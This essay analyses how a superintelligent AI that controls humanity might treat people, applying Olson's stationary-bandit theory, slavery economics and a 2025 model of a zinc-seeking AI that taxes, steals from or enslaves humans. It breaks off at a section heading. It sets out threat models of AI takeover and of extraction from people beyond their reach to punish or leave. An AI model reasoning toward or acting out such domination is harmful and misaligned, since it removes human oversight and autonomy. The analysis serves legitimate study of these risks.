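# Would an AI Ruler With a Stake in Human Welfare Keep People Like Livestock or Zoo Animals?

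## What it would mean for an AI to keep people as livestock or zoo animals

Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. Much of the writing about it concerns whether such a system would destroy humanity, and a smaller part concerns what would follow if it took control and had something to gain from leaving people alive. People under such a ruler are compared to cattle, which a farmer feeds for what they yield, and to zoo animals, which a keeper wants to have and to look at. In both comparisons the ruler has a stake in its subjects, meaning that it gains something from their continued existence or condition, whether output, information or the satisfaction of a preference. It is unclear how far such a stake would lead an AI to treat people in ways they would accept.

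### Ranchers, wolves and shepherds

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson used the livestock comparison to dispute writers who called autocracies predatory. He argued that a settled autocrat is closer to a rancher, who makes sure his cattle have water and protection, than to a wolf hunting elk.

Olson came to the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a roaming bandit whose army Feng defeated. The puzzle was why people would prefer a thief who stayed to one who moved on.

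Olson argues that when bandits come and go, each takes whatever he finds, and the victims stop producing things they will only lose. A bandit who stays, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, takes from the same population year after year. He does better by taking only a part, because people who keep something go on working and he can tax them again. He drives off rival thieves, forbids murder and maiming because every subject is a source of tax, and pays for public goods such as peace and order when they raise taxable income enough. Olson calls the motive an encompassing interest, meaning a stake large enough that the ruler bears a substantial share of the whole society's losses and gains. An autocrat who collects a third of all income loses a third of whatever a bad harvest destroys, while a pickpocket in the same country loses very little.

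None of this makes the ruler generous, because an autocrat, Olson argues, is like someone who owns all the wealth in the country, including the people, and has an incentive to charge a monopolist's rate for everything. Olson opens with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy the best government because a king owns the country and will look after it, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. Olson accepted the point about repairs but thought the analogy misleading. Economists have a formal tax model of the point at which such a ruler stops spending and starts taking.

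The rancher is also not quite like Olson's autocrat, who leaves people part of their income because they would otherwise work less. A rancher does not need to motivate cattle, and leaves them nothing they could save, trade or refuse to hand over. How closely an AI's subjects would resemble cattle therefore depends partly on whether the AI needed their willing effort.

Socrates and Thrasymachus argue over a similar image in the first book of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). Socrates argues that a doctor, as a doctor, seeks the patient's advantage rather than his own, and that a true ruler does the same for his subjects. Thrasymachus, who holds that justice is the advantage of the stronger, replies that Socrates cannot tell a shepherd from a sheep. Shepherds fatten their flocks for their own good or their masters', he says, and rulers think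 of their subjects the same way. *The Good Shepherd*, a LibreTexts teaching commentary, explains that on this view a ruler keeps the peace, organizes festivals and manages the economy because that is how an intelligent shepherd of people gets the most out of them.

Socrates objects that Thrasymachus is describing a banqueter who wants to eat the sheep or a money-maker who wants to sell them, not a shepherd. The shepherd's art, he says, aims only at what is best for the sheep. Pay comes from the separate art of earning wages, which the shepherd also practises. Similarly, a sea voyage may improve a pilot's health, but nobody calls piloting medicine for that reason, and a doctor who collects a fee has not turned medicine into money-making.

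Socrates and Thrasymachus could both be right, because they are to some extent answering different questions. Socrates is defining the shepherd's skill, while Thrasymachus is predicting how people who have it will use it. The person who knows best what is good for sheep may also send them to slaughter, and Socrates' definition does not settle whether the art of tending sheep or the art of profiting from them prevails when the two conflict. Shorey's notes quote Herrick's line "Kings ought to shear, not skin their sheep", which comes close to Olson's advice to a tax collector. Neither Socrates nor Thrasymachus gives the people being ruled, whom the sheep represent, any part in governing.

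### Three reasons to keep people

An AI could keep people alive for quite different reasons, and comparisons to animals tend to blur them. The outcomes fall into three groups, according to what the ruler gets from people.

In the husbandry outcome, the AI keeps people for what they produce and, like Thrasymachus' shepherd, cares for them only as far as doing so serves its own ends. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc that people own and can keep producing. Thompson reasons that a patient AI that enslaved these people would still give its "human assets" healthcare, food and education if that maximized what it could extract over the long run, and would avoid torture to the extent that torture reduced output.

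In the zookeeper outcome, the AI wants people to exist, or wants to observe them, but has no use for their output. The label comes from one of Max Tegmark's scenarios. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as an all-powerful AI keeping some humans around, who lament their fate. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the Grok models, offered a hopeful version of this rationale in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. He argued that eliminating them would lose information in exchange for a minuscule increase in the number of robots. He also said that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Patel summarized the view as the AI "just keeps us around because we're interesting."

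In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) calls the comparison with rocks far too easy, because people would have to be more interesting than everything else the AI could make with the same resources. He also doubts that the survivors would be having a good time if an AI reshaped humanity to be as interesting as possible. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests a more specific reason for keeping people. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) might guard humanity as a kind of insurance, in case some human experiences depend on a biological body and no machine can reproduce them. This is one of eight candidate principles in the paper, and Van Belle acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for them.

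An AI that kept people to observe them might need only a sample of humanity, whereas a farmer wants as many animals as are profitable to keep. But if the AI wanted to learn how people develop when left alone, it would have a reason to leave them alone, within whatever limits it had set. This kind of zookeeper might interfere with daily life less than a farmer would.

The custodian outcome differs from both because the AI values people's welfare for its own sake while holding all the power. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, has proposed something close to it. Fortune (2025) reported his view that developers should give AI models a maternal instinct: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, the hope is that such an AI would want humans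 to be happy. Hinton chose this example because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

A baby controls its mother only by crying to someone who already cares, though, and only over matters that she treats as needs. Hinton contrasts this with today's AI assistants, saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Hinton sees this as a merit, since people will be unable to dismiss a superintelligence anyway. It also means that everything depends on the mother's values being right at the start and staying right.

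Real keepers often mix these motives. A dairy farmer may be fond of the cows, and a zoo may sell tickets. But a change in circumstances can weaken one motive and leave another intact. If machines can mine the zinc more cheaply, the husbandry reason for keeping people disappears. If the AI learns all it wanted to know, or finds something more interesting, the zookeeper's reason weakens. A custodian would still have a reason to keep people in both cases, because that reason doesn't depend on what people can supply.

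### What the word "care" covers

When people say that a farmer, a parent or a government cares for someone, they may mean at least four different things. Survival means that the subject stays alive. Productivity is how much the subject produces of what the ruler wants, such as work or goods. Welfare is how well the subject's life goes in health, comfort and experience. Autonomy is the power to direct one's own life and to share in deciding how one is ruled. In a free and prosperous country the four often rise together, which is probably why people use the word "care" for all of them. Even Olson, who is careful about motives, describes a society's income and welfare as growing with the same spending on public goods.

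Survival, productivity, welfare and autonomy can also move in opposite directions. Suppose, to extend Thompson's zinc example with invented figures, that a thousand people live in a mining settlement where ten die each year and the yearly output is 100 tonnes. An AI takes over, vaccinates everyone, cleans the water and makes the shafts safe, and yearly deaths fall to four. It also assigns each person to the job they do best, separates families to fill the rosters, and lengthens shifts by using a drug that keeps tired people accurate. Output rises to 130 tonnes. The miners are now lonely and exhausted, they have no choice of work or home, and the AI has closed the council where they used to argue about such things. Their welfare and autonomy have fallen, but the AI would look like an excellent ruler in a report that covered only deaths and output.

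The AI in this example is not cruel, and it would correct anything that left it with less zinc. It would reunite the families if loneliness led to accidents, and withdraw the drug if it shortened working lives by enough. This is revenue-maximizing care, meaning the level and kind of care that yields the ruler the largest net gain. Under it, welfare improves only where suffering substantially reduces that gain.

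Autonomy is more complicated, because a ruler has more reason to grant some parts of it than others. People who can plan their own work and keep part of the proceeds may produce more, so Olson's autocrat has an interest in promising to respect their property. He does not have the same interest in letting them help decide who rules, or on what terms. Olson points out that no judge in an autocracy can hold the ruler to his promises, since by definition he can overrule every judge. Subjects may therefore have a good deal of practical freedom, but only for as long as it suits the ruler.

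A zookeeper AI may improve people's survival without caring about their productivity. Its effect on their welfare depends on whether their misery would spoil what it wants to see. A custodian AI deliberately improves both survival and welfare. People's autonomy under it depends on whether it considers autonomy part of a good life, and they cannot overrule its judgment.

### Endorsement as the test

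To judge any of these arrangements, we need a standard other than the ruler's own account. Olson observes that autocrats of all kinds usually claim that their subjects want them to rule. An AI could make the same claim and have survey results to support it.

Endorsement here means informed approval by people who could have refused the arrangement and whose approval the ruler did not manufacture. Preference alone is not enough. Feng's subjects no doubt sincerely preferred him to White Wolf, but nobody offered them the option of having neither, so their preference shows only that Feng was the better of two bandits.

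The condition about manufacture comes from a worry that the philosopher Bernard Williams turned into a principle. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) states the principle this way: acceptance of a justification for power should not be the product of that same coercive power. Williams also wrote, in a passage that *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2013) quotes, that people "can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise", so the absence of complaint proves little. Aytac argues that the principle is hard to reconcile with Williams's wider aim of drawing political norms from political life itself, but that dispute is about where the principle gets its authority, and the practical worry remains either way. The worry is greater with a superintelligence than with a warlord. Hinton has suggested, as TechCentral.ie reports, that such a system could manage adults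 much as an adult manages a three-year-old with sweets. People may also come to approve without any drilling, because they stop wanting what they cannot have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

The test here is endorsement rather than welfare because an all-powerful ruler would be the one to decide what counts as a life going well. Asking whether people endorse the arrangement leaves that judgment to them. It also leaves the answer open, since informed people with a real alternative might choose a custodian over governing themselves. Someone who thinks that a good life consists entirely of good experiences would still use welfare as the only test, and would see nothing missing from the lives of a happy herd.

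Existing governments meet this demanding standard only in part, because hardly anyone has had a practical chance to refuse the state they were born into. It is better to treat endorsement as a matter of degree, based on how much people knew, what they would have lost by refusing, and who shaped their opinions.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody has observed a superintelligent ruler, so all the evidence is indirect. Economists can work out what a self-interested ruler would provide under stated assumptions, and check whether those assumptions still hold when the ruler is a machine that might not need its subjects, but they cannot derive what goals the machine will have. Scenario writers can show that an arrangement is coherent and draw out the features readers object to, but a vivid scenario is not more probable than a dull one.

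Farms and zoos have left long records of how keepers treat animals when they profit from the animals' bodies or from displaying them. Animals, however, can't endorse or refuse the arrangement. People who were owned or ruled for profit could do both, and their history is the closest human parallel, although their masters were also human, needed their labour and had reason to fear revolt. Researchers can use experiments and surveys to ask people directly whether they would accept such a ruler, but respondents risk nothing by accepting or rejecting an imaginary one. Companies that earn money from AI products already have a stake in their users, and their conduct can show which aspects of care bring in revenue, though these users can still leave.

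## Economic theory of a ruler who profits from its subjects

Olson described how a stationary bandit spends money on his subjects in order to tax them. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) turns this description into a mathematical model of how much such a ruler would take and how much he would spend. The ruler in the model neither cares about his subjects nor fears them, so he provides for them only because he has a stake in what they produce.

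### How much the ruler takes and provides

The ruler makes two decisions. He sets a tax rate, t, which is the fraction of all income that he takes. He also spends an amount G on public goods such as roads, courts and defence, which make people's work more productive. Potential output, Y(G), is what people would produce with those public goods if nobody taxed them. Because taxes discourage work and investment, people actually produce only a share r(t) of it, and the share falls as the tax rises. Actual output is therefore r(t)·Y(G). The ruler collects a fraction t of that and pays for the public goods, which leaves him with

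t·r(t)·Y(G) − G.

Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate this problem in slightly more general notation and derive two conditions that the ruler's best choice must meet. One concerns the tax rate. When the ruler raises the tax a little, he takes a larger slice of what people produce, but they also produce less. He goes on raising it until the gain and the loss cancel out, which happens when

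r(t) + t·r′(t) = 0,

where r′(t), a negative number, is the rate at which r falls as the tax rises. This is the revenue-maximizing rate, and any higher tax would bring in less money. The condition does not contain G, so the ruler charges the same rate whether he provides many public goods or few.

The other condition concerns spending. One more unit of public goods costs the ruler 1 and raises actual output by r(t)·Y′(G), where Y′(G) is the extra potential output from that unit. He collects only a fraction t of the increase, so he stops spending when t·r(t)·Y′(G) = 1, or

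r(t)·Y′(G) = 1/t.

Under what Olson calls the reciprocal rule, an autocrat who collects a third of all income stops increasing public spending when the last dollar raises national income by only three dollars. One of the three comes back to him in tax, which covers what he spent. He gives no weight to the other two, which go to his subjects.

Olson applies the same rule to taking. If the revenue-maximizing tax rate is one third, the last dollar the autocrat collects reduces national income by three dollars. He bears one dollar of that loss, so he breaks even. Similarly, a lobby that represents 1 percent of a country's income has a reason to keep pressing for favours until each additional dollar it wins costs society a hundred.

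### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that r = 1 − t, so that a 10 percent tax reduces output by a tenth of its potential, and that Y = 20√G, so that each additional unit of public goods raises output by less than the one before.

The ruler maximizes t(1 − t)·20√G − G. The product t(1 − t) reaches its maximum of 1/4 at t = 1/2, so he then maximizes 5√G − G by setting G = 6.25. Potential output is then 50 and actual output is 25. The ruler collects 12.5, spends half on public goods and keeps the rest. His subjects keep 12.5.

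Now suppose the subjects set the same kind of tax for their own benefit and spend all the revenue on public goods. They keep (1 − t)²·20√G, and their budget balances when t(1 − t)·20√G = G. Substituting the value of G from the budget into the first expression gives 400·t(1 − t)³, which is largest at t = 1/4. At that rate, they spend about 14.1 on public goods and keep about 42.2.

| Who decides | Tax rate | Public goods | Actual output | Ruler's surplus | Subjects keep |
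|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody provides public goods | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ruler, for revenue | 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| The ruler, taxing only to cover the same public goods | 14.6% | 6.25 | 42.7 | 0 | 36.4 |
| The subjects | 25% | 14.1 | 56.3 | 0 | 42.2 |

Olson's defence of the stationary bandit holds in this example, since people who would otherwise have nothing keep 12.5. But they would keep more than three times as much if they governed themselves. The third row of the table shows that about four fifths of the difference comes from the tax and one fifth from the shortage of public goods such as roads and courts, so an inspector who looked only at those goods would miss most of the loss.

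The amount of public goods is an unreliable guide for another reason. The 1996 model treats the supply of labour as fixed, but McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, lets people choose how much to work in response to both lower income and higher tax rates. Heavy taxation can then shrink the economy so much that a selfish ruler invests more in public goods than a benevolent one would, to make up part of the loss. The selfish ruler's economy may even be more productive. McGuire also simplifies in the ruler's favour by assuming that he knows exactly how people will respond to his decisions and spends nothing on staying in power.

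### Rulers who live partly by their own work

An autocrat who collects half of a country's income has a large stake in it but still taxes at the rate that maximizes revenue. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority whose members earn their own incomes in the market will take less for itself than an autocrat would. They also prove that a majority that earns a large enough share of market income, which they call a super-encompassing interest, takes nothing for itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

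Olson illustrates this with a majority that earns a third of national income and mistakenly copies an autocrat's tax rate of one third. The last dollar it collects again reduces national income by three dollars. The majority loses one dollar in tax revenue, as the autocrat would, and another in its own earnings, so it would do better to lower the tax.

In the worked example, a ruling group that earns a quarter of all market income and pays the same tax as everyone else would lower the tax rate from one half to one third. A group that earns a third or more would choose a rate of one quarter and spend all the revenue on public goods, which is what the subjects would choose for themselves. People outside the ruling group would then do as well as they would under self-government, although they had no say in the decision.

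So the kind of stake matters as well as its size. In this example, a ruler who earns a third of a country's income by working in it does no harm to everyone else, while one who takes half of that income in tax is very costly to them. The first ruler has a reason to hold back because he also pays the tax he imposes on others. A ruler who lives entirely on what he takes has no such reason, however much he depends on his subjects' prosperity.

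### What an owner spends on each person

The autocrat leaves his subjects some income because they work less when they keep less. If people worked equally hard at any tax rate, r would always equal 1, and the autocrat in the worked example would tax at 100 percent, spend 100 on public goods and keep the remaining 100. According to Azfar and McGuire, a perfectly governed society that could raise taxes without discouraging work would add public goods until the last unit produced exactly one unit of output. The autocrat would provide this same ideal amount but leave his subjects no income.

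People with no income need someone to feed them, so this ruler is now an owner who must decide how much to spend on each person's care. As another illustration, suppose that caring for one person costs c per year, that bare subsistence costs 1, and that each person produces √(c − 1) units of output. Someone at subsistence produces nothing, and each additional unit of spending on food, medicine and training raises output by less than the one before.

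If an owner has a fixed number of people, values each unit of output at 4, and spends c on each person, the profit per person is 4√(c − 1) − c. Profit is largest at c = 5, which is five times the subsistence level. Each person then produces 2 units, worth 8.

Another owner has a fixed budget and can breed as many people as the budget will support. This owner wants the most output per unit of spending, √(c − 1)/c, which is largest at c = 2. A budget of 100 then keeps 50 people, who produce 50 units in total. Spending 5 on each person would support only 20 people, who would produce 40. If the budget doubles, the owner keeps 100 people at the same standard. A farmer deciding how many animals to put in a shed makes a similar choice, and so would Thompson's zinc-hungry AI if it controlled how many people were born.

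The two owners also respond differently when people's work becomes more valuable. If each unit of output is worth 8 instead of 4, the owner with a fixed number of people raises spending from 5 to 17 per person. People share in any such rise in value because this owner cannot add more people instead. The owner who can breed more people still spends 2 on each, and the whole benefit goes into increasing the population.

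If a unit of output is worth less than 2, neither owner can cover the cost of keeping anyone. Both owners therefore give at least 2 as long as keeping people pays, and then have no reason to keep them at all, so care does not shrink gradually towards subsistence as people become less useful. As a historical example of this threshold, Olson argues that the simplest hunting and gathering bands had little reason to keep slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to repay the cost of guarding them. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, likewise notes that there is no point in owning people when labour is so abundant that another worker adds no more than his own subsistence.

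In this illustration c includes only care that raises output, so neither owner spends anything on comforts that leave output unchanged.

### When owners use pain and when they use reward

An owner who can decide how well people are kept must still get them to work. Fenoaltea compares supervision backed by pain with ordinary rewards, and argues that the choice between them depends on whether the job mainly requires effort or care. Overseers can drive someone who carries ore, because they can see whether he is moving, and fear or anger may make him stronger. Fear helps much less with work that requires care, and a resentful worker can do lasting damage to vines, tools or animals.

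Fenoaltea finds this pattern in mining. In the silver mines of Potosí, in the Andes, forced workers did the unskilled carrying and grinding, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were free. Slave miners in the Chocó in Colombia gained their freedom at high rates, which Fenoaltea explains by the fact that they worked placer mines, where extracting the metal took more care than strength. He finds the same pattern in farming. He estimates that the assets a slave in the American South could ruin by carelessness were worth about a quarter of the average slave's price. On a Roman vineyard, the improvements to the land alone, divided among the slaves who worked it, were worth about as much as an ordinary slave, so a Roman owner had far more to lose from a worker who did not care about the job.

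How an owner can best motivate slaves also depends on what he can observe. *Slavery and Information*, a 2013 article on the freeing of slaves, starts from jobs in which the master knows much less than the slave about how well the work is going. Because the master cannot punish negligence he cannot detect, he does better to reward good results, sometimes with freedom. In both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves in such jobs were more likely to be freed.

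Profit does not explain every such reward. John McDonogh, who ran a brickmaking and building business in New Orleans, let his slaves buy their freedom. He turned down $5,000 for a man who could have bought his own freedom for $600. Fenoaltea concludes that the scheme "smacks of philanthropic consumption", since an owner who wanted only money would have sold the man. An ordinary plantation slave had no realistic hope of buying freedom.

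Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2010), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model the use of force more formally. An employer offers a worker a contract and also chooses a level of coercion, g, which stands for anything that makes refusal costly, such as armed guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. A worker who refuses gets the value of the best alternative, u, minus g. The worker accepts only if

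expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ u − g.

Each unit of coercion therefore lets the employer offer terms that are one unit worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion makes people work harder but always lowers the total welfare of worker and employer, because the employer spends resources on shifting well-being from the worker to itself. They also show that a worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because such an employer wants more effort, would have to pay for good results more often, and so saves more by using force. A coerced worker may still earn a high income, because the employer still pays for success. A ruler's accounts could therefore record high incomes for subjects who would leave at once if they could.

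In this model, when workers' alternatives (u) improve, the employer demands less effort and uses less force. A shortage of workers does not always protect them, because it also raises the price of what they produce, which makes force more profitable. An owner may feed scarce workers better but also restrict them more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why forced labour declined in western Europe after the Black Death, when serfs could find work in towns, but spread in eastern Europe as the population fell there. They suggest that in the east, farm prices probably rose by more than the peasants' alternatives improved.

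### Self-government that changes nothing

Rewards of this kind give people some control over their work and earnings, and property rights give them more. *Calculating Bandits*, a paper on how autocrats choose institutions, concludes that in many cases an autocrat extracts the most by creating and protecting private property and keeping expropriation low enough that production stays high.

A ruler might even let his subjects run a council with the power to tax and spend as it liked. Azfar and McGuire prove that a perfectly democratic local government under a central autocrat would do nothing. The autocrat already taxes people at a far higher rate than they would choose for themselves, so the harm from any further tax would outweigh the benefit of the extra public goods.

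In the worked example, the autocrat takes half of all income and provides public goods of 6.25. Suppose the council adds a tax of one percentage point and spends the proceeds, about 0.25, on more public goods. The new spending raises output by almost exactly as much as the new tax lowers it, so output barely changes and the extra tax reduces what people keep from 12.5 to about 12.2. A tax cut would help them, but the council has no power to make one.

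Azfar and McGuire argue that when an ethnic majority exploits a minority, giving the minority its own local government will not help if the majority can still tax it. Their proof assumes that the two governments provide interchangeable public goods and compete peacefully. A real local government could also be a place to organize resistance, which would give the autocrat a reason other than revenue to close it.

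### Progress that threatens the ruler

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, examine rulers who do have something to fear from their subjects. They ask why rulers have so often opposed railways, factories and secure property rights, which would have given them more income to tax. They argue that a ruler may block an improvement because it makes him easier to replace, and they call this the political replacement effect.

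A new technology can enrich a rival group, which then uses its money to compete for power. It can also weaken the ruler's defences. Acemoglu and Robinson imagine a ruler who stations his troops in the regions he knows are likely to rebel. After a large economic change, he no longer knows which regions those are, so he has to spread the same troops across the whole country, and each region becomes easier to lose.

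In their model the improvement is free and multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. The number μ measures how hard it is to replace the ruler, and γ measures how much of that security he gives up by adopting the improvement. If he adopts it, he stays in power with probability ½ + μ. If he blocks it, the probability is ½ + γμ − (α − 1), where the last term reflects people's wish for a ruler who would let them have the improvement. (A result above 1 counts as 1, and a result below 0 counts as 0.) He adopts it when

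α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

In an example where the improvement raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and γ = 2, a ruler with no special security (μ = 0) has a 50 percent chance of staying in power if he adopts the improvement and a 40 percent chance if he blocks it, so he adopts it. At μ = 0.2, his chances are 70 percent if he adopts it and 80 percent if he blocks it. He blocks it because the extra output does not make up for the added risk (1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, which is less than 0.8). At μ = 0.5, nobody can remove him in either case, so he adopts the improvement and collects more tax.

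Rulers are thus most likely to block development when they are fairly secure but still worried. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this idea to nineteenth-century history. The landed aristocracies of Britain and Germany were secure enough to accept industry, while the monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared for their position and opposed it. They quote the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote that officials in Austria-Hungary came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Russia began to industrialize only after its defeat in the Crimean War, when backwardness had itself become dangerous, and the unrest that followed in its cities led to the revolution of 1905. These cases fit the theory well, but Acemoglu and Robinson use them as illustrations, which are weaker evidence than a test.

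An improvement that raises total output could leave everyone better off, including the ruler, if the people paid him for losing power. But once he has lost it, he cannot make them keep a promise to compensate him. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, says a key implication of their wider theory is that those in power sometimes choose institutions that are inefficient for society.

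Robinson (1999), in *When is a State Predatory?*, reaches a similar conclusion about public investment that is productive but also helps outsiders contest power. He argues that rulers underinvest when holding power brings large benefits and the country is rich in natural resources. A ruler with a mine or an oilfield depends less on his people's prosperity and has more to lose if they remove him.

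In this theory, a ruler whom nobody can replace has no reason to keep his people ignorant or poor, and may allow much freedom that one who fears being replaced would forbid. But he still charges the highest tax he can. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the only limit on that rate is his subjects' ability to move some production into an informal economy, where he cannot tax it.

### Short reigns and uncertain heirs

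McGuire and Olson's model assumes that the ruler acts as though he will collect taxes indefinitely. Olson warns that this makes the model too optimistic about real autocrats. A ruler who cares only about the coming year will seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. He will also default on his debts and print money regardless of the inflation that follows. If he gives no thought to the future, he behaves like a roving bandit even though he stays in one place.

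Whether a ruler gains more by taxing property or seizing it depends on how patient he is. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. The ruler can seize it and gain 100 now, or leave it alone and collect 10 this year and every year after. His discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain next year is worth to him compared with the same gain now. The taxes are worth 10/(1 − d) to him, which exceeds 100 only if d is above 0.9. Even a perfectly patient ruler would seize the mill if he had more than a one in ten chance of losing power each year, because he might not be there to collect the later taxes.

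Succession makes the problem worse. Olson points out that any body strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one, so an absolute ruler cannot allow such a body to exist. Nobody can then be sure who will rule next or how that person will behave. Olson thinks this helps to explain why so many societies accepted hereditary rule, even though the king's son is very unlikely to be the most able candidate. A known heir makes a struggle for the throne less likely and gives the king a reason to care about the country after his death. Olson also remarks that the king's subjects have good reason to be sincere when they wish him a long life.

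People who expect a worse successor invest less today, which hurts even a patient ruler. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts, and he expects autocracies to perform well for no more than a generation or so.

A ruler who lived for ever and faced no rivals would leave the mill alone, honour his debts and repair the roads. He would still charge 50 percent in the worked example, because that is the rate a patient and secure ruler chooses.

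### When people would be better off without the ruler

In the worked example, people produce nothing without public goods, so any ruler improves their lives. Azfar and McGuire make the same assumption, setting output at zero when there are neither taxes nor public goods. This assumption builds the stationary bandit's advantage over anarchy into the model. If the subjects could produce and keep 15 without a ruler, they would be worse off keeping 12.5 under him.

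Olson's own account suggests this can happen. He writes that small groups of hunter-gatherers usually keep the peace by voluntary agreement, because each family receives a noticeable share of the benefit. He thinks such agreements fail in large populations, where someone who helps keep order bears the whole burden and receives perhaps a millionth of the gain. The case for the stationary bandit is therefore much stronger for a nation than for a village.

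*A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001) challenges the comparison more directly. In its model, a state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends can leave both output and popular welfare lower than under anarchy or even organized banditry. The state may protect people and provide other public goods, but its rulers choose the kinds that increase revenue, which do not necessarily increase welfare. The ability to provide such goods can even make people worse off once the rulers adjust the tax.

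A simple example, not taken from Moselle and Polak, shows how a useful public good can harm a ruler's subjects. Suppose that villagers produce 100 and can hide half of it in the hills, out of the tax collector's reach. The ruler takes the other half. He then pays for a road that raises output to 110 but also lets his collectors reach the hills, so the villagers can hide only 40 percent. His revenue rises to 66, while the villagers keep 44, which is less than the 50 they kept before the road was built.

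*Anarchy and Development*, a paper on the poorest countries, goes further and argues that where nothing constrains those in power, citizens do best without state courts, state police or state-supplied public goods. Whether that is true depends on how well people in a particular place can keep order among themselves. Moselle and Polak need to assume less, because they show only that people can lose from being ruled even while the ruler keeps the peace. They also note that such a state may look from the outside like one its people agreed to set up.

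## The same theory applied to a superintelligent AI

Thompson's November 2025 paper puts a superintelligence in the place of Olson's bandit. It examines the zinc-seeking AI in several cases, which differ mainly in how people can resist it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed the paper as a serious model in a field that has few, and added that the point is to build a literature rather than to treat one paper as final.

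### While people can still punish, leave or stop producing

If people have a strong government, the AI can buy zinc or steal it. Stealing is cheaper, but fines, cuts to its electricity or limits on its computing power would leave it worse off than if it had bought the zinc. So it buys as long as the threat of punishment is credible, and for that, people must lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Thompson accepts that people may sensibly tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

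If no government can punish the AI, people may still be able to get away from it. Thompson supposes that several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and that people can move part of their production from one territory to another. If an AI takes everything this year, people move production away and it has less to take next year, so a patient AI takes only a part and people stay. All the AIs still steal, but people have some choice among them. This protection ends if the AIs collude or if one of them outgrows the rest.

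People may have some protection even against an AI that expects only one chance to rob them. They can produce just enough zinc for their own use, which leaves so little to steal that the AI is better off ignoring them or paying in advance for more. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa, and presents it as the bleakest case. But by the model's payoffs, people who sell on credit do as well as people protected by a government, and better than people taxed by an AI. This protection depends on the AI being unable to force people to work, which is a large assumption about a superintelligence.

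### An AI with no rivals

The case closest to Olson's has a single AI that nobody can punish or escape. Each year it can buy people's zinc, tax it or steal all of it. It never buys, because taxing always brings in more, so it chooses between taxing and stealing.

Let S be what the AI gains in the year it steals everything, and T what it gains in a year of taxing. After a theft, people have little reason to produce, so the AI gains only s in every later year. S is larger than T, which is larger than s. The AI's discount factor is δ.

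An AI that taxes for ever receives T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to

T/(1 − δ).

An AI that steals receives S at once and s in each later year, which adds up to

S + δs/(1 − δ).

It taxes if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by taking everything instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the discounted value of the output that the theft destroys.

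Suppose S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.67. Stealing brings it 60 more than taxing in the first year and 30 less in every year after that. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be well above the threshold. Unlike a person, a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence always lies in the future. Thompson concludes that a superintelligence would probably rule as a rational autocrat and might even nurture people. The worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor leave.

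Thompson adds that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or due process before it takes anything, because people who trusted such limits would produce more. Olson's point that no judge can hold an autocrat to his promises applies even more strongly here, since the AI is assumed to be beyond punishment. It would keep its promises only while the future zinc it would lose by breaking them made them worth keeping.

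The paper closes with the enslaving AI described earlier, which provides healthcare, food and education to the extent that they are profitable. Thompson defines enslavement as owning the right to someone's output without paying the market price for it, so the reasoning about taxation also applies here. The AI's self-interest would give people "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", but the argument gives no protection against cruelty that raises output.

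### Four tests of the model

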